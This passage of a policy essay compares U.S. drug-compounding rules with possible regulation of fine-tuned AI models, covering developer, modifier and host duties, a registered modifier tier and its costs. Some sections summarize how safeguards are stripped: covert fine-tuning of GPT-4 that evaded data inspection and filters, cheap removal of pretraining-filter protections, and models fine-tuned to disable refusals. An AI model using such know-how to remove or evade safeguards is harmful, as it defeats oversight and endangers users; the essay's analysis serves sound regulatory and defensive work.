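That saves almost $1,800 a year, and for someone who cannot pay the higher price, the realistic alternative may be no treatment. A fair account of the risks of compounded drugs has to include the harm of going untreated. The American Action Forum replies that compounding doesn't fix the causes of high prices, such as gaps in insurance coverage, and may reduce the pressure to fix them. This is a reasonable point about policy, but it doesn't help patients who can't afford the drug now.

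Some patients do need a customized drug, such as those allergic to an ingredient in the approved product, but the claim of individual need is weak for most of a market this size. The FDA (2026) advises that compounded drugs are only for patients whose medical needs an approved drug cannot meet. A lower price is not such a need. If Congress wanted compounding to make drugs cheaper, it could say so and set safety standards to match. Without such a law, sellers had to describe a cheaper product as a personalized one.

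The manufacturers have a lot of money at stake. If 1.5 million patients each paid what Kinkade pays, they would spend $4.5 billion a year on compounded versions. Novo Nordisk has repeatedly named compounding as a barrier to its growth while also questioning the quality of compounded drugs. Eli Lilly has sued compounders, including Empower. The safety concerns may still be valid, but the manufacturers' commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

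The government has also changed which drugs it lets pharmacies compound. In October 2026, while the FDA was putting pressure on GLP-1 compounders, its parent department decided to let small pharmacies make six unapproved peptides, according to *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (Lupkin, 2026).

### A customized model with three million users

Suppose an AI law requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a regulated model to compare its safety with the original's, but exempts versions adapted to a single client with a small amount of training. A company builds a companion app from a vetted open-weight model. It first trains the model to be warmer and to keep conversations going. Each new user then picks a name, a tone and three interests from a menu, and the company trains a tiny adapter to match those choices.

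Three million people sign up. The company has technically made three million customized versions, each with one user and each below any threshold for compute or downloads, but they are effectively one product. If the first round of training made the model more likely to agree with a suicidal user, it did so in every version, and no one was required to check for this.

For a limit on scale to keep mass-produced copies out of the exemption, the regulator should add up the users of all versions from one maker and its affiliates that start from the same model and share the same main change. The total should include private users, whom the company can count from its own accounts. An exemption for small customizations has to define "small," even though the number of users is a poor trigger on its own, for the reasons given in the previous section.

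The regulator may then count versions separately only if they pass the test of need. A consultancy that trains 300 models for 300 hospitals, each on that hospital's own notes, can show that the versions do different jobs. The companion app's menu is closer to the added vitamin B12. A large number of clients doesn't by itself disprove need, because thousands of clinics may genuinely need the same Portuguese-language model, but the regulator has good reason to look further when thousands of clients submit identical statements of need.

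AI regulators could ask for better proof than a prescriber's signature. The Portuguese clinic can run MedGemma and its own version on the same hundred notes and show that the original makes more mistakes. The companion company could try to show that its adapters do something for a user that a line of instructions to the original would not. If it can't, its versions should count as one product. A modifier with a handful of users should not have to prove anything unless the use is dangerous or the modifier has removed safeguards. The FDA similarly leaves alone a pharmacy that fills four prescriptions.

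Temporary exceptions need the same care. A developer might withdraw a model that hospitals depend on, and a regulator might let the hospitals use a hastily adapted substitute before anyone has fully tested it. The weight-loss case suggests setting an end date and requiring makers to report how many users they have from the first day, because an exception is much harder to end once a million people rely on it.

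### Why copying a model is different

The rule against copies should not itself carry over to AI. Copying a model is often useful, and many open-weight licences allow it. A hospital that runs an exact copy of MedGemma shouldn't have to show a special need, and a lower price is a good reason to choose a copy.

Exact copies also raise fewer safety concerns for models than for drugs. A compounder makes its copy from scratch, possibly with impure ingredients or in a dirty room, so the patient takes on new risks to get a drug that already exists. An exact copy of a model adds no such risks if the settings and safeguards are the same. Drug law counts it against a compounder if its product is within 10 percent of the approved one, but a small measured difference from the vetted original is the best argument against further oversight of a modified model.

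Drug law also restricts copies because companies would have less incentive to pay for clinical trials if anyone could sell the same drug without running them. An AI safety regulator has no need to protect developers' sales in this way. Developers that publish their weights under an open licence have already accepted copying, and those that keep their weights private can use contracts and the courts against a competitor that distils their model. Like Novo Nordisk, original developers will be tempted to describe cheaper rivals as unsafe. A regulator can test that claim by running the same prompts through both models, which is far easier than finding out what was in a million vials.

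## Dividing duties among original developer, modifier and host

A rule about which modified versions to oversee doesn't settle who has to act when one is dangerous. The original developer, the modifier and the host could each leave it to the others to act, as state and federal officials did with the New England Compounding Center.

### Three approaches and their costs

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, mainly for the EU and Britain. Lawmakers could put duties directly on modifiers, require original developers to limit the harm that modification can do, or pass no new rules and rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance.

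If modifiers have duties of their own, a regulator can act against whoever made the dangerous change, and well-meaning modifiers can know what the law requires of them. Even a duty only to register would let the regulator identify them. But the rules would have to cover a large and varied group. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organizations to more than 18,000 during 2023. If many modifiers had to write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its setting), there might not be enough experts to write them or enough officials to read them properly.

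Placing duties on original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on precautions several of them already take. But a regulator may then have no power over a modifier who does harm anyway. Developers might also respond by forbidding modification altogether, or by storing customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they are monitoring use.

Negligence law already requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. It can cover risks that no legislator foresaw, and it places little burden on careful modifiers because it applies only after harm occurs. But an injured person has to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the injury, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. Guidance is quicker to issue, and a court may use it to decide what counts as reasonable care, but a careless modifier can ignore it.

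Williams and colleagues recommend combining parts of all three in sequence. Governments should issue guidance for original developers and modifiers now. Laws on original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Regulators should then watch for harm from modified models, and impose duties on some modifiers if the first two steps aren't enough.

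This plan depends on lawmakers regulating original developers, on those developers having measures that work, and on regulators being able to recognize harm from modified models. The last condition is the plan's weakest point. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce" and suggest that the difficulty of proving a causal link may be one reason. A regulator who waits for proven harm could wait a long time while harm continues. The tests of medical models described earlier are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model dangerous to patients, so there is no need to document victims before imposing a light duty to test such versions.

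### What still works once the weights are public

Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty for original developers. Most of them assume that the developer controls access to the model.

| Duty of the original developer | On its own service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Test what modification could do | Works | Works only before release |
| Screen customers | Works against known offenders | Fails once one recipient shares the file |
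| Monitor fine-tuning | Works, but attackers can disguise their data | Fails, except for versions that modifiers publish |
| Restrict changes | Works | Fails unless the model itself resists retraining |
| Leave a safety margin | Works | Works, but the margin must be wider |
| Set licence terms | Works; the developer can close an account | Works mainly against companies it can identify |
| Share information with modifiers | Works | Works |

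Customer screening has a precedent in chemicals. EU law requires sellers of certain ingredients for explosives to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, and to report suspicious purchases. That makes sense for a substance that people use up and have to buy again, but a user only has to download a model once.

Monitoring can fail even on the developer's own service. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to follow harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of training data and the filters. Restrictions based on compute are also weak. One of the paper's examples, a ban on fine-tuning with more than 10 percent of the original compute, would still allow the small fine-tunes that can weaken safeguards.

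A safety margin, or buffer, allows for capabilities that modifiers might add. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if it scores 60 or higher on a test of help with cyberattacks, and its own experiments show that fine-tuning can raise the score by 12 points. It should release the model only if it scores below 48. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level when the weights are open, because more people can modify the model and nobody can revoke their access. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, developed the framework with Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models.

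Developers can temporarily keep some control by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* both propose tiers of release, and the latter suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users. Staging gives the developer time to find problems before the final release but offers no protection afterward.

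Sharing information takes the least effort of any duty in the table, and it works equally well for open and closed models. A developer can tell modifiers which changes weakened the safeguards in its own experiments, supply a baseline test, and publish the model's training compute, which modifiers in the EU need for their legal calculations.

### Whether a model can resist harmful retraining

Restrictions would survive release if developers could build models that are hard to retrain for harm. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One adds protection to a finished model, for instance by training it to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The other filters dangerous material out of the data before training.

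Defences added to stop modification from removing a model's safeguards have done badly in independent tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one kind of modification while keeping most of its general ability.

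*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data filtered to remove text on dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. In the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe this as more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after training.

However, a tenfold increase still leaves the cost low if it started very low. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard. The original team's four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so one run needs a little under ten chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

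The same researchers then tested filtering on models that process protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The effect was stronger in larger models. The team then fine-tuned filtered models on the missing sequences. Restoring the largest model's performance took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

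The cost rose with model size, so it would presumably be higher for a leading language model. An attacker also needs suitable data and some skill, which may be a greater obstacle than the price of computing. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user pastes into the conversation or a search tool retrieves. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It therefore offers little protection against a medical fine-tune that starts giving reckless advice.

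A law that required open-weight models to withstand retraining would therefore require something no developer can yet do. It could reasonably require developers to measure how easily their safeguards can be removed and to consider the result before release. Few developers do so. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

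### What modifiers don't know about their own models

Only the modifier knows what it changed and why, so it is the natural party to test the result. But it may know little about the original model. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their full training data, and they may keep their safety prompts private for good reasons, as Google did with MedGemma. A company that trains such a model on customer emails can see that it now writes better emails, but won't know whether the model has also become more willing to explain how to forge a prescription unless it tests for that.

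A modifier who holds the weights can examine, retrain or repair the model, while a customer of a fine-tuning service can only send prompts and read the answers, and depends on the service for everything else. Williams and colleagues suggest that the modifier with the weights may therefore be better equipped to find and reduce risks, even though it is harder to supervise.

Modifiers could have six duties: registering, documenting changes, testing, restoring or adding safeguards, reporting incidents, and keeping internal policies. A modifier wouldn't have to do all of this from scratch. It could add a page to the original developer's documentation, or show that its version stays within the limits of the original safety case.

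That second option works only if the original developer publishes its safety case in a form others can use, including the prompts, the settings and the original model's score. Any rule that requires modifiers to test should therefore also require original developers to supply these materials. If a developer wants to keep its prompts secret, an outside body could hold them and run the test on request.

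### What hosts can see and do

Once a model's weights are public, hosts are among the few parties that can still limit users' access to modified versions. Tse and colleagues describe several kinds of modifier, from ordinary users who change nothing to professional teams that can retrain a large model. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards if a professional team has already done it and uploaded the result. Taking down the upload therefore helps, even if copies remain elsewhere.

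Hosts already have content policies and remove some models that break them, but Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify violating models reliably. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Tse and colleagues note that the original developer's restrictions also don't reliably carry over when somebody uploads a derivative.

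A host would find it difficult to test every model. Hugging Face gained about 530,000 public models between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. Testing each with 1,140 prompts would mean generating and judging almost three million answers a day, and a judge that wrongly flagged 3 percent of safe answers would produce about 85,000 false alarms daily. A host could more sensibly test versions that are advertised as having safeguards removed, are spreading quickly, or have been reported.

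The problems a host can fairly be expected to notice depend on the service it provides. A platform that only stores files sees the file, the account and the number of downloads. A company that runs the model for others could also check prompts and answers, and one that runs the training could check the training data, as Microsoft does for fine-tuning jobs on its cloud. It therefore makes sense to require a company that runs the training to screen the data, but not to require a platform that only stores files to monitor conversations.

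One company may also have several roles. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines put the weights of its model Inkling on Hugging Face and offers to fine-tune it on its own service, Tinker. The company used data generated by other companies' open models in the last phase of Inkling's training. It is therefore an original developer and a host, and it has built partly on other developers' models. The law should attach duties to each activity, so that a company can't escape a host's duties by calling itself a developer.

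Williams and colleagues leave open whether hosts need regulation of their own. A few modest duties seem justified: showing the parent model and its licence on every derivative, keeping contact details for makers of widely used models, and responding to credible reports within a fixed time.

### Regulating large developers as organizations

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base regulation on the company instead of the model. Under their sample wording, the law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. The requirements could range from regular disclosures to oversight close to that of nuclear plants.

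They argue that individual models are a poor unit for regulation. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their models, so a rule that applies to each "new model" leads to repeated disputes about what counts as one. A covered company could instead report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it has found, whatever it calls the models. Some risks also come more from the company's conduct, such as protecting its research secrets carelessly or failing to vet employees, than from any particular model.

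A spending test is a sensible trigger for original developers' duties. Unlike the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws, it would cover well-funded start-ups with few sales and exclude large companies in other industries. Original developers' regular reports could cover what they have learned about outsiders' modifications.

But it covers almost no modifiers. The start-up that spent $56 million retraining a powerful model would be at less than 6 percent of the threshold. The medical software firm, the anonymous uploader and most hosts would not be covered either. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognize the general problem, writing that if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest investing heavily in more resilient infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal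 liberty.

Ball and Ramakrishnan treat this as a possible future, but the leading open-weight models are already close behind the closed ones, so regulators can't put the question off for long. Regulators can both supervise large developers as organizations and give modifiers a few duties of their own. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their approach should be the only one.

### Whether liability would discourage open release

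Developers of open-weight models have good reason to fear being held responsible for what strangers do with their models. Suppose one in 10,000 of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives caused a loss of $5 million. If Alibaba had to pay for all those losses, it would owe about $75 million for models it gave away. It couldn't set a price that covered the risk, and an insurer would struggle to estimate it, so the safest response would be to stop publishing weights.

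That would have drawbacks. Useful customization would be lost, and Tse and colleagues add that it would hinder research that needs access to a model's internal workings and concentrate power in a few companies. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes safe open-weight models as public goods because they spread safety work among many people. Z.AI and Thinking Machines have a commercial interest in open release, but the benefits they describe are real.

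One reply is that a duty of care at release is much narrower than liability for every derivative. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, which is a standard for their own conduct. A developer could meet it by running worst-case tests, leaving a safety margin and warning modifiers, and would not become liable merely because a stranger later used a derivative to cause serious harm.

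Another reply is that if the developer bears none of the cost, it falls on the modifier or, when nobody can find the modifier, on the victim, who had no say in the release and could not have made it safer. Some deterrence is also desirable. If tests show that a few hundred dollars of retraining would turn a model into a competent assistant for biological weapons, the law should discourage its release.

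The objection is convincing against automatic liability for other people's changes, but much weaker against duties the developer can complete before publishing. Vague duties could still frighten small developers, so a law should list the required steps and limit the expensive ones to the most capable models. If a developer took the steps required of it and reported the results honestly, the law could then protect it from claims over later changes by strangers.

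### Generic drugs, aircraft and compounding

Williams and colleagues look at how other industries handle changes to approved products. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show the regulator that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. By analogy, a modifier would show that its version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original model.

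This comparison is weak because a generic is supposed to be the same as the original, while people modify models to make them different. Aircraft are closer in that respect. Every aircraft design needs a type certificate. A company that wants to add new wingtips to save fuel, for example, must test how the change affects the whole aircraft and obtain a supplemental type certificate. Authorities require less for minor changes and may require a new type certificate for a fundamental redesign. Fine-tuning a model is like adding the wingtips, since a change meant to improve one thing can affect the behaviour of the whole.

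Both systems start from a government-approved product and require official permission for each significant change. Few governments approve AI models, and there are too many modified versions for a regulator to examine each one as aviation authorities examine wingtips. Drug compounding is closer to AI in both respects.

Compounding law also assigns responsibility differently from the plan Williams and colleagues propose. The manufacturer of an approved drug has no duty to supervise the pharmacies that compound it, so Novo Nordisk didn't have to inspect compounded semaglutide. The compounder is responsible for what it makes, and public authorities supervise the compounder. A similar approach to AI would place duties first on modifiers, and original developers would not have to supervise them.

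Rules for modified models shouldn't follow those for drug compounding entirely, because a modifier, unlike most compounders, starts with the original developer's own product, including its flaws. The original developer could reasonably be held responsible for what it released and what it told people about it, and the modifier for the effects of the change.

### A harmful fine-tune sold to fifty clinics

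Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model and trains it on 20,000 conversations between doctors and patients. It sells the result to fifty clinics as an advice assistant and publishes the weights on a host. On a public test about overdoses, the original model gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of questions, and the firm's version gives unsafe answers to 20 percent. The firm measured only whether patients liked the replies. A patient who has taken too many painkillers asks the assistant whether to go to hospital. It advises rest, and the patient suffers liver damage.

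| Party | Duty before the injury | Duty after learning of it | When it should answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Test the model, warn that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, supply the overdose test | Warn other modifiers | If it hid a flaw or misreported its results |
| Software firm | Compare its version with the original for this use; fix it or don't sell it | Tell the clinics, stop supplying the version, report the incident | In this case, as the main party at fault |
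| Host | Show the parent model and licence; keep the firm's contact details | Check the report, then label or remove the file | For later harm, if it ignored a credible report |
| Clinics | Ask for test results on the intended use | Stop using the assistant | If they installed it without asking |

The firm bears most of the responsibility because it chose the data and the use, and could have found the problem with an existing test. Not meaning to weaken the safeguards is no excuse, since the developer had warned the firm this could happen. If the developer had given no warning and supplied no test, it should share the blame. If the original model had already failed 20 percent of the questions while its model card claimed 2 percent, the developer would bear most of the blame.

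The host did nothing wrong by storing a medical model that nobody had complained about. But if a researcher sent the host the test results in March, a hospital downloaded the model in April, and the host did nothing until May, the host should share responsibility for any harm at that hospital. If the host had also run the firm's training job, it would have had more responsibility from the start, because it could have tested the finished model before handing it over.

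The case would be hardest if no software firm were involved. If an anonymous account had published the model and a clinic had installed it directly, the patient would have no modifier to sue. The clinic should then take over the modifier's duty to test, because it chose to expose patients to a model with no accountable maker.

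## Creating a registered middle tier

A clinic that buys its model from a known supplier, with published test results, avoids the problem of the missing maker. In 2013 Congress tried to give hospitals suppliers of this kind by letting drug compounders register with the FDA under section 503B. A registered compounder may make drugs in batches, without a prescription for each patient, and ship any quantity to any state. In return it accepts duties that a traditional pharmacy doesn't have.

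### The terms of the bargain

The table draws mainly on *FDA oversight of drug manufacturing and compounding* (Wosińska, Auchincloss and Bernstein, 2024), which compares the two kinds of compounder with ordinary drug manufacturers.

| | Traditional compounding pharmacy | Outsourcing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription for a named patient | Required, though a pharmacy may prepare a limited stock in advance, generally enough for 30 days | Not required |
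| Shipping to other states | Nominally up to 5 percent of prescription orders, but the FDA doesn't enforce this | No limit |
| Sale through wholesalers | Supplies the patient directly | Banned |
| Federal registration and fee | None | Every year |
| Production standards | Standards written for pharmacies, which the states enforce | Federal manufacturing standards, with some allowances |
| Product reports to the FDA | None | Twice a year |
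| Serious adverse events | No duty to tell the FDA | Must report them to the FDA |
| Label | No federal duty to identify the drug as compounded | Must identify the drug as compounded |
| Routine inspection | By the state; the FDA usually comes only after a complaint | By the FDA, on a schedule based on risk |

A compounder that registers gives up a valuable exemption from federal manufacturing standards to gain the right to make stock for sale.

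The fee is a small part of the cost of becoming an outsourcing facility. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a facility paid $20,726, or $6,829 if it qualified as a small business with annual sales of $1 million or less, according to FDA's *Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). A repeat inspection after a failed one cost another $20,486. By contrast, experts estimated that a hospital pharmacy would have to invest $3 million to $10 million to meet the manufacturing standards.

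The fees also pay for very little of the oversight. According to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress Compounding Quality Act FY 2025*, the agency spent $1.7 million in fee money on overseeing these facilities, 5 percent of the total spent on that work. That implies total spending of about $35 million, or more than $350,000 for each of the 97 facilities that registered that year. To recover the full cost, the FDA would have had to charge about sixteen times the standard fee, which would probably have driven many facilities out.

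The fee also does not depend on risk. Unless its sales are low enough, a facility that makes five vials of a drug pays the same standard rate as one that makes more than 100,000.

### How many compounders registered

Registration began slowly. By mid-January 2014, two months after the act, 14 of an estimated 3,000 compounders that made sterile injections had registered, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive. By April 2016, 91 had registered at some point, but the GAO found that many withdrew before the FDA scheduled an inspection, RAPS reports.

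The number then stayed between about 70 and 80 for years. It was 73 in September 2018 and 72 in June 2021. More recently, it grew from 83 in September 2024 to 93 a year later. FDA's public register, *Registered Outsourcing Facilities*, listed 98 on August 10, 2026, 24 of which had first registered since the start of 2025.

The FDA expects 87 facilities in fiscal 2027, including eight small businesses, according to Lachman Consultants, a drug-industry consultancy. The apparent decline may not be real, because the agency's forecast of 84 for fiscal 2026 was too low. The number will be clearer in January, since any facility that hasn't renewed and paid by December 31 loses its status.

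Fewer than 100 of roughly 3,000 sterile compounders have registered, but most probably don't need to, since a pharmacy that fills prescriptions for named patients can lawfully stay in the lower tier. A better measure of the tier's success is how much of the trade in batches made without prescriptions has moved to registered facilities, and there is good evidence on this for hospitals.

### What hospitals bought, and why

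The Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, surveyed 601 hospitals between October 2017 and January 2018, and 94 percent replied. Investigators checked the suppliers that hospitals named against the FDA's register. According to the office's report, *Most Hospitals Obtain Compounded Drugs From Outsourcing Facilities* (2019), 89 percent of the hospitals that bought compounded drugs from outside compounders used only registered facilities, 9 percent used both registered and unregistered suppliers, and 2 percent used only unregistered ones.

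These figures count hospitals, not doses, and leave out doctors' offices and other buyers. Still, four years after the act, registered facilities dominated this part of the market.

At least three things changed together, so the 89 percent can't be credited to the statute alone. The statute made it illegal to sell batches without registering. The 2012 outbreak made hospitals more worried about quality and liability. And in January 2014 the FDA commissioner wrote to hundreds of hospitals, urging them to press their suppliers to register. In the survey, 92 percent of hospitals rated registration as extremely important in choosing a supplier, while only 58 percent said the same of cost. Hospitals answering a government watchdog had some reason to overstate their concern for quality, but their purchases were consistent with their answers.

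Hospitals' own pharmacies provide a rough way to separate the law's effect on registration from the effect of buyers' demands. Federal law also forbids unregistered hospital pharmacies from making and distributing drugs without prescriptions, even inside the hospital. But no outside customer was asking these pharmacies to register, and the FDA had proposed to tolerate the practice within limits. Fewer than 2 percent of the hospitals that made such drugs had considered registering, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found only one that had registered.

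The comparison is imperfect, because a hospital would have had to rebuild its pharmacy, while a commercial compounder could spread the cost over many customers. Still, it suggests that a legal requirement achieves little when the regulator won't enforce it and no customer insists on it. Pressure from customers alone would probably have been weak too, because without the act hospitals would have had no federal standard to demand and no list to check suppliers against.

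### Why firms join, stay out or leave

The FDA hired consultants to study the industry each year. The consultants mostly reported what facilities and customers told them, and the agency didn't check those statements.

Firms register as outsourcing facilities because hospitals want ready-to-use products that save staff time. Customers interviewed for FDA's 2022 study of these facilities called the products indispensable and valued the federal manufacturing standards and longer shelf lives. The facilities make their money on large batches of standard products, such as syringes for operating rooms, which bring more predictable profits.

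Cost keeps others out. FDA's *Compounding Outsourcing Facilities Annual Study* (2020) describes low profit margins and facilities that relied on expensive consultants because they couldn't apply the manufacturing standards on their own. Differing state rules added to the burden, since a facility that ships nationally may need to satisfy dozens of state regulators as well as the FDA.

Smaller firms, those struggling with state rules, and those with another business to fall back on, such as a traditional pharmacy, leave most often. FDA's 2021 study of outsourcing facilities also reports that the industry's output fell by 35.9 percent from 2019 to 2020. The pandemic explains some of that drop, because hospitals postponed operations. FDA is still trying to understand why firms leave, and Axios' *FDA to query compounding pharmacies amid safety concerns* (2025) describes plans for a further survey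 on how finances affect that choice.

High standards also caused problems for buyers. Almost half of the hospitals in the 2017 survey had trouble getting all the drugs they wanted from outside compounders. This was partly due to a shortage of raw materials, but facilities that earn most from large batches also have little reason to make small ones. An AI tier could have the same effect. If each modified version carries a high fixed cost, registered firms will serve large hospital chains and neglect a clinic that needs a model in Portuguese.

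### Who would register, and what they would gain

The AI tier should cover businesses that supply modified versions of regulated models to unrelated customers. This would clearly include the consultancy that trains 300 models for 300 hospitals and the organizations that repackage other developers' models on Hugging Face. The clinic in Portugal would not need to join because it modifies a model only for its own doctors, much as a traditional pharmacy prepares a drug for its own patients.

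Deciding what to offer AI modifiers in exchange for registering is harder, because they have no approval requirement to be exempted from. If the law imposes no requirements on firms that don't register, registration is only a quality mark that firms pay for.

So legislators would have to set a stricter default first. Suppose the law required anyone who sells modified versions of a regulated model to have an outside tester compare every release with the original before delivery. A registered firm could instead run most of these tests itself, using a procedure that the regulator has checked, and its customers could rely on the results. Registration could also entitle the firm to the original developer's test prompts, baseline results, and early warning of any flaw in the original. A small firm can't easily get any of these on its own, and the developer can share secret prompts more safely with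 a firm it can identify.

One registration should be valid throughout the country, or throughout the EU. The outsourcing facilities' trouble with state rules shows that a national tier loses much of its value if its members must still deal with every local authority.

### Duties that carry over

| Duty of an outsourcing facility | Counterpart for a registered modifier |
|---|---|
| Federal manufacturing standards | A written procedure for training and testing, and repeat tests after each retraining |
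| Product reports twice a year | A record of every version and its customers, with the public entry updated at each release |
| Label identifying the drug as compounded | Label identifying the model as modified, by whom and from what |
| Reports of serious adverse events | Reports of serious incidents, with the number of users |
| None toward the drug's manufacturer | Notice to the original developer |

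**Version records.** A report every six months suits a product line that changes slowly. A firm that retrains its model monthly would replace it six times between reports. The firm should therefore update its registry entry at each release and keep a private record of which customer uses which version. Without that record, it wouldn't know which customers to warn about a faulty version.

The firm should test a version again whenever it retrains it, moves it to a new original model, changes its safeguards or tools, or sells it for a new use. It should also test again if the original developer issues a warning. Each test should compare the version with the vetted original, as under a change plan.

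**Labelling.** A nurse can see from the label on a batch of compounded drugs that the product didn't go through FDA approval. A label on a modified model should likewise keep users from assuming that the original developer tested that version. It might read: "Modified from MedGemma 4B by Example Health. Google has not tested this version." Below that, the firm would list the uses and languages it tested, the date of the last test, and any safeguards it removed. The label should appear in the product that doctors use as well as on the download page, which they may never see.

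A firm also shouldn't be free to advertise itself as government-approved, as some sellers of compounded drugs have done.

**Incident reports.** An AI regulator should ask for the number of users along with each report, so that it can estimate how often incidents occur. The FDA couldn't do this for compounded weight-loss drugs. The regulator could use the reporting deadlines in the state AI laws.

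The experience of outsourcing facilities suggests some limits on reporting duties. In *Comments on Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the Outsourcing Facilities Association, the industry's trade body, complains that following up reports takes longer than the FDA estimates. Facilities have to chase clinics and patients for answers to the agency's questions, often about events that weren't serious. The association also wants to know what the FDA does with the information. An industry group has an interest in lighter duties, but both complaints are plausible. A registered modifier should have to report only serious incidents individually, and its contracts should oblige customers to help it investigate. The regulator should publish what it learns from the reports.

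Compounding has no precedent for requiring modifiers to notify the original developer, but the duty makes sense for AI models because modified versions can inherit flaws from the original. If three modifiers separately report that their versions give wrong doses for children, the original developer can check whether its own model is the cause and warn everyone else. For an ordinary release, the notice would need only the names of the version and its parent model. It shouldn't include customers' names or training data, because the original developer may sell a competing product.

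### What registration would cost a ten-person firm

A firm with ten employees might sell 40 fine-tuned versions, each to a different client. Nobody has measured what such a firm would spend, so every figure below except the fee and the pay rate is an assumption.

- **Labour:** An hour costs $107. This is the FDA's average pay and benefits per staff-year in fiscal 2024, $192,601, divided by 1,800 working hours.
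- **Releases:** The firm retrains each version twice a year, which makes 80 releases.
- **Tests:** Each release and its original answer the same 1,140 prompts, the number calculated earlier for detecting a rise from 2 to 4 percent in harmful answers. That gives 2,280 answers per test, at one cent each to generate and have a judge model label them.
- **Checking:** Staff check a tenth of the judge's labels at two minutes each, which takes 7.6 hours, and spend another four hours setting up the test and reading the failures.
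- **Prompts:** The versions cover eight kinds of use. The firm writes 200 of the prompts for each use, at ten minutes per prompt, and the original developer supplies the rest.

| Item | Further assumptions | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing 80 releases | 11.6 hours each | 928 | $99,300 |
| Writing prompts | 1,600 prompts a year | 267 | $28,500 |
| Repairing failures | One release in ten fails; 30 hours to repair and retest | 240 | $25,700 |
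| Records, labels and notices | Two hours per release | 160 | $17,100 |
| Incident reports | Twelve a year, ten hours each | 120 | $12,800 |
| Procedures, training and inspections | A fixed 150 hours | 150 | $16,100 |
| Computing | 88 tests, including the eight retests | | $2,000 |
| Outside tester | Repeats four of the tests at $5,000 each | | $20,000 |
| Registration fee | Same as an outsourcing facility's in fiscal 2026 | | $20,700 |
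| **Total** | | **1,865** | **about $242,000** |

The cost is about $6,000 per version, and the work would occupy one of the ten employees full time. If all ten are paid at the same rate, the total across all versions equals about an eighth of the firm's payroll. That is a serious expense for a small company, though far less than the millions a hospital would need to turn its pharmacy into an outsourcing facility. If the firm's engineers cost twice as much per hour, the total rises to about $442,000.

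Computing is less than 1 percent of the cost. Staff time spent on testing, repairs and paperwork for releases makes up almost 60 percent, so the total depends heavily on how often the firm retrains. Each release takes 16.6 hours of this work on average. If the firm retrained monthly, it would make 480 releases a year and need almost 8,000 hours, or more than four full-time employees, which no ten-person company could manage.

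The regulator could cut the cost by letting registered firms test each procedure instead of fully testing every version. Suppose the 40 versions come from eight procedures, one for each kind of use. Twice a year, the firm runs the complete test on one version from each procedure and gives the other 32 an automated test that takes an hour of staff time. The total falls to about $170,000. This is riskier because two runs of the same procedure can differ by several percentage points, so the firm should choose the fully tested versions at random and test more of them if the results vary widely.

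Under the stricter default, an unregistered competitor with the same 80 releases would pay outside testers $400,000 a year, at $5,000 a test, before the cost of any repairs. That would make registration the cheaper choice, whereas under current law the competitor would pay nothing.

### The modifiers who won't volunteer

The obvious objection to a voluntary tier is that only careful firms will join. Compounding gives this some support. Many patients who bought copied weight-loss drugs through websites chose mostly by price, and few would have known to ask whether a supplier was registered.

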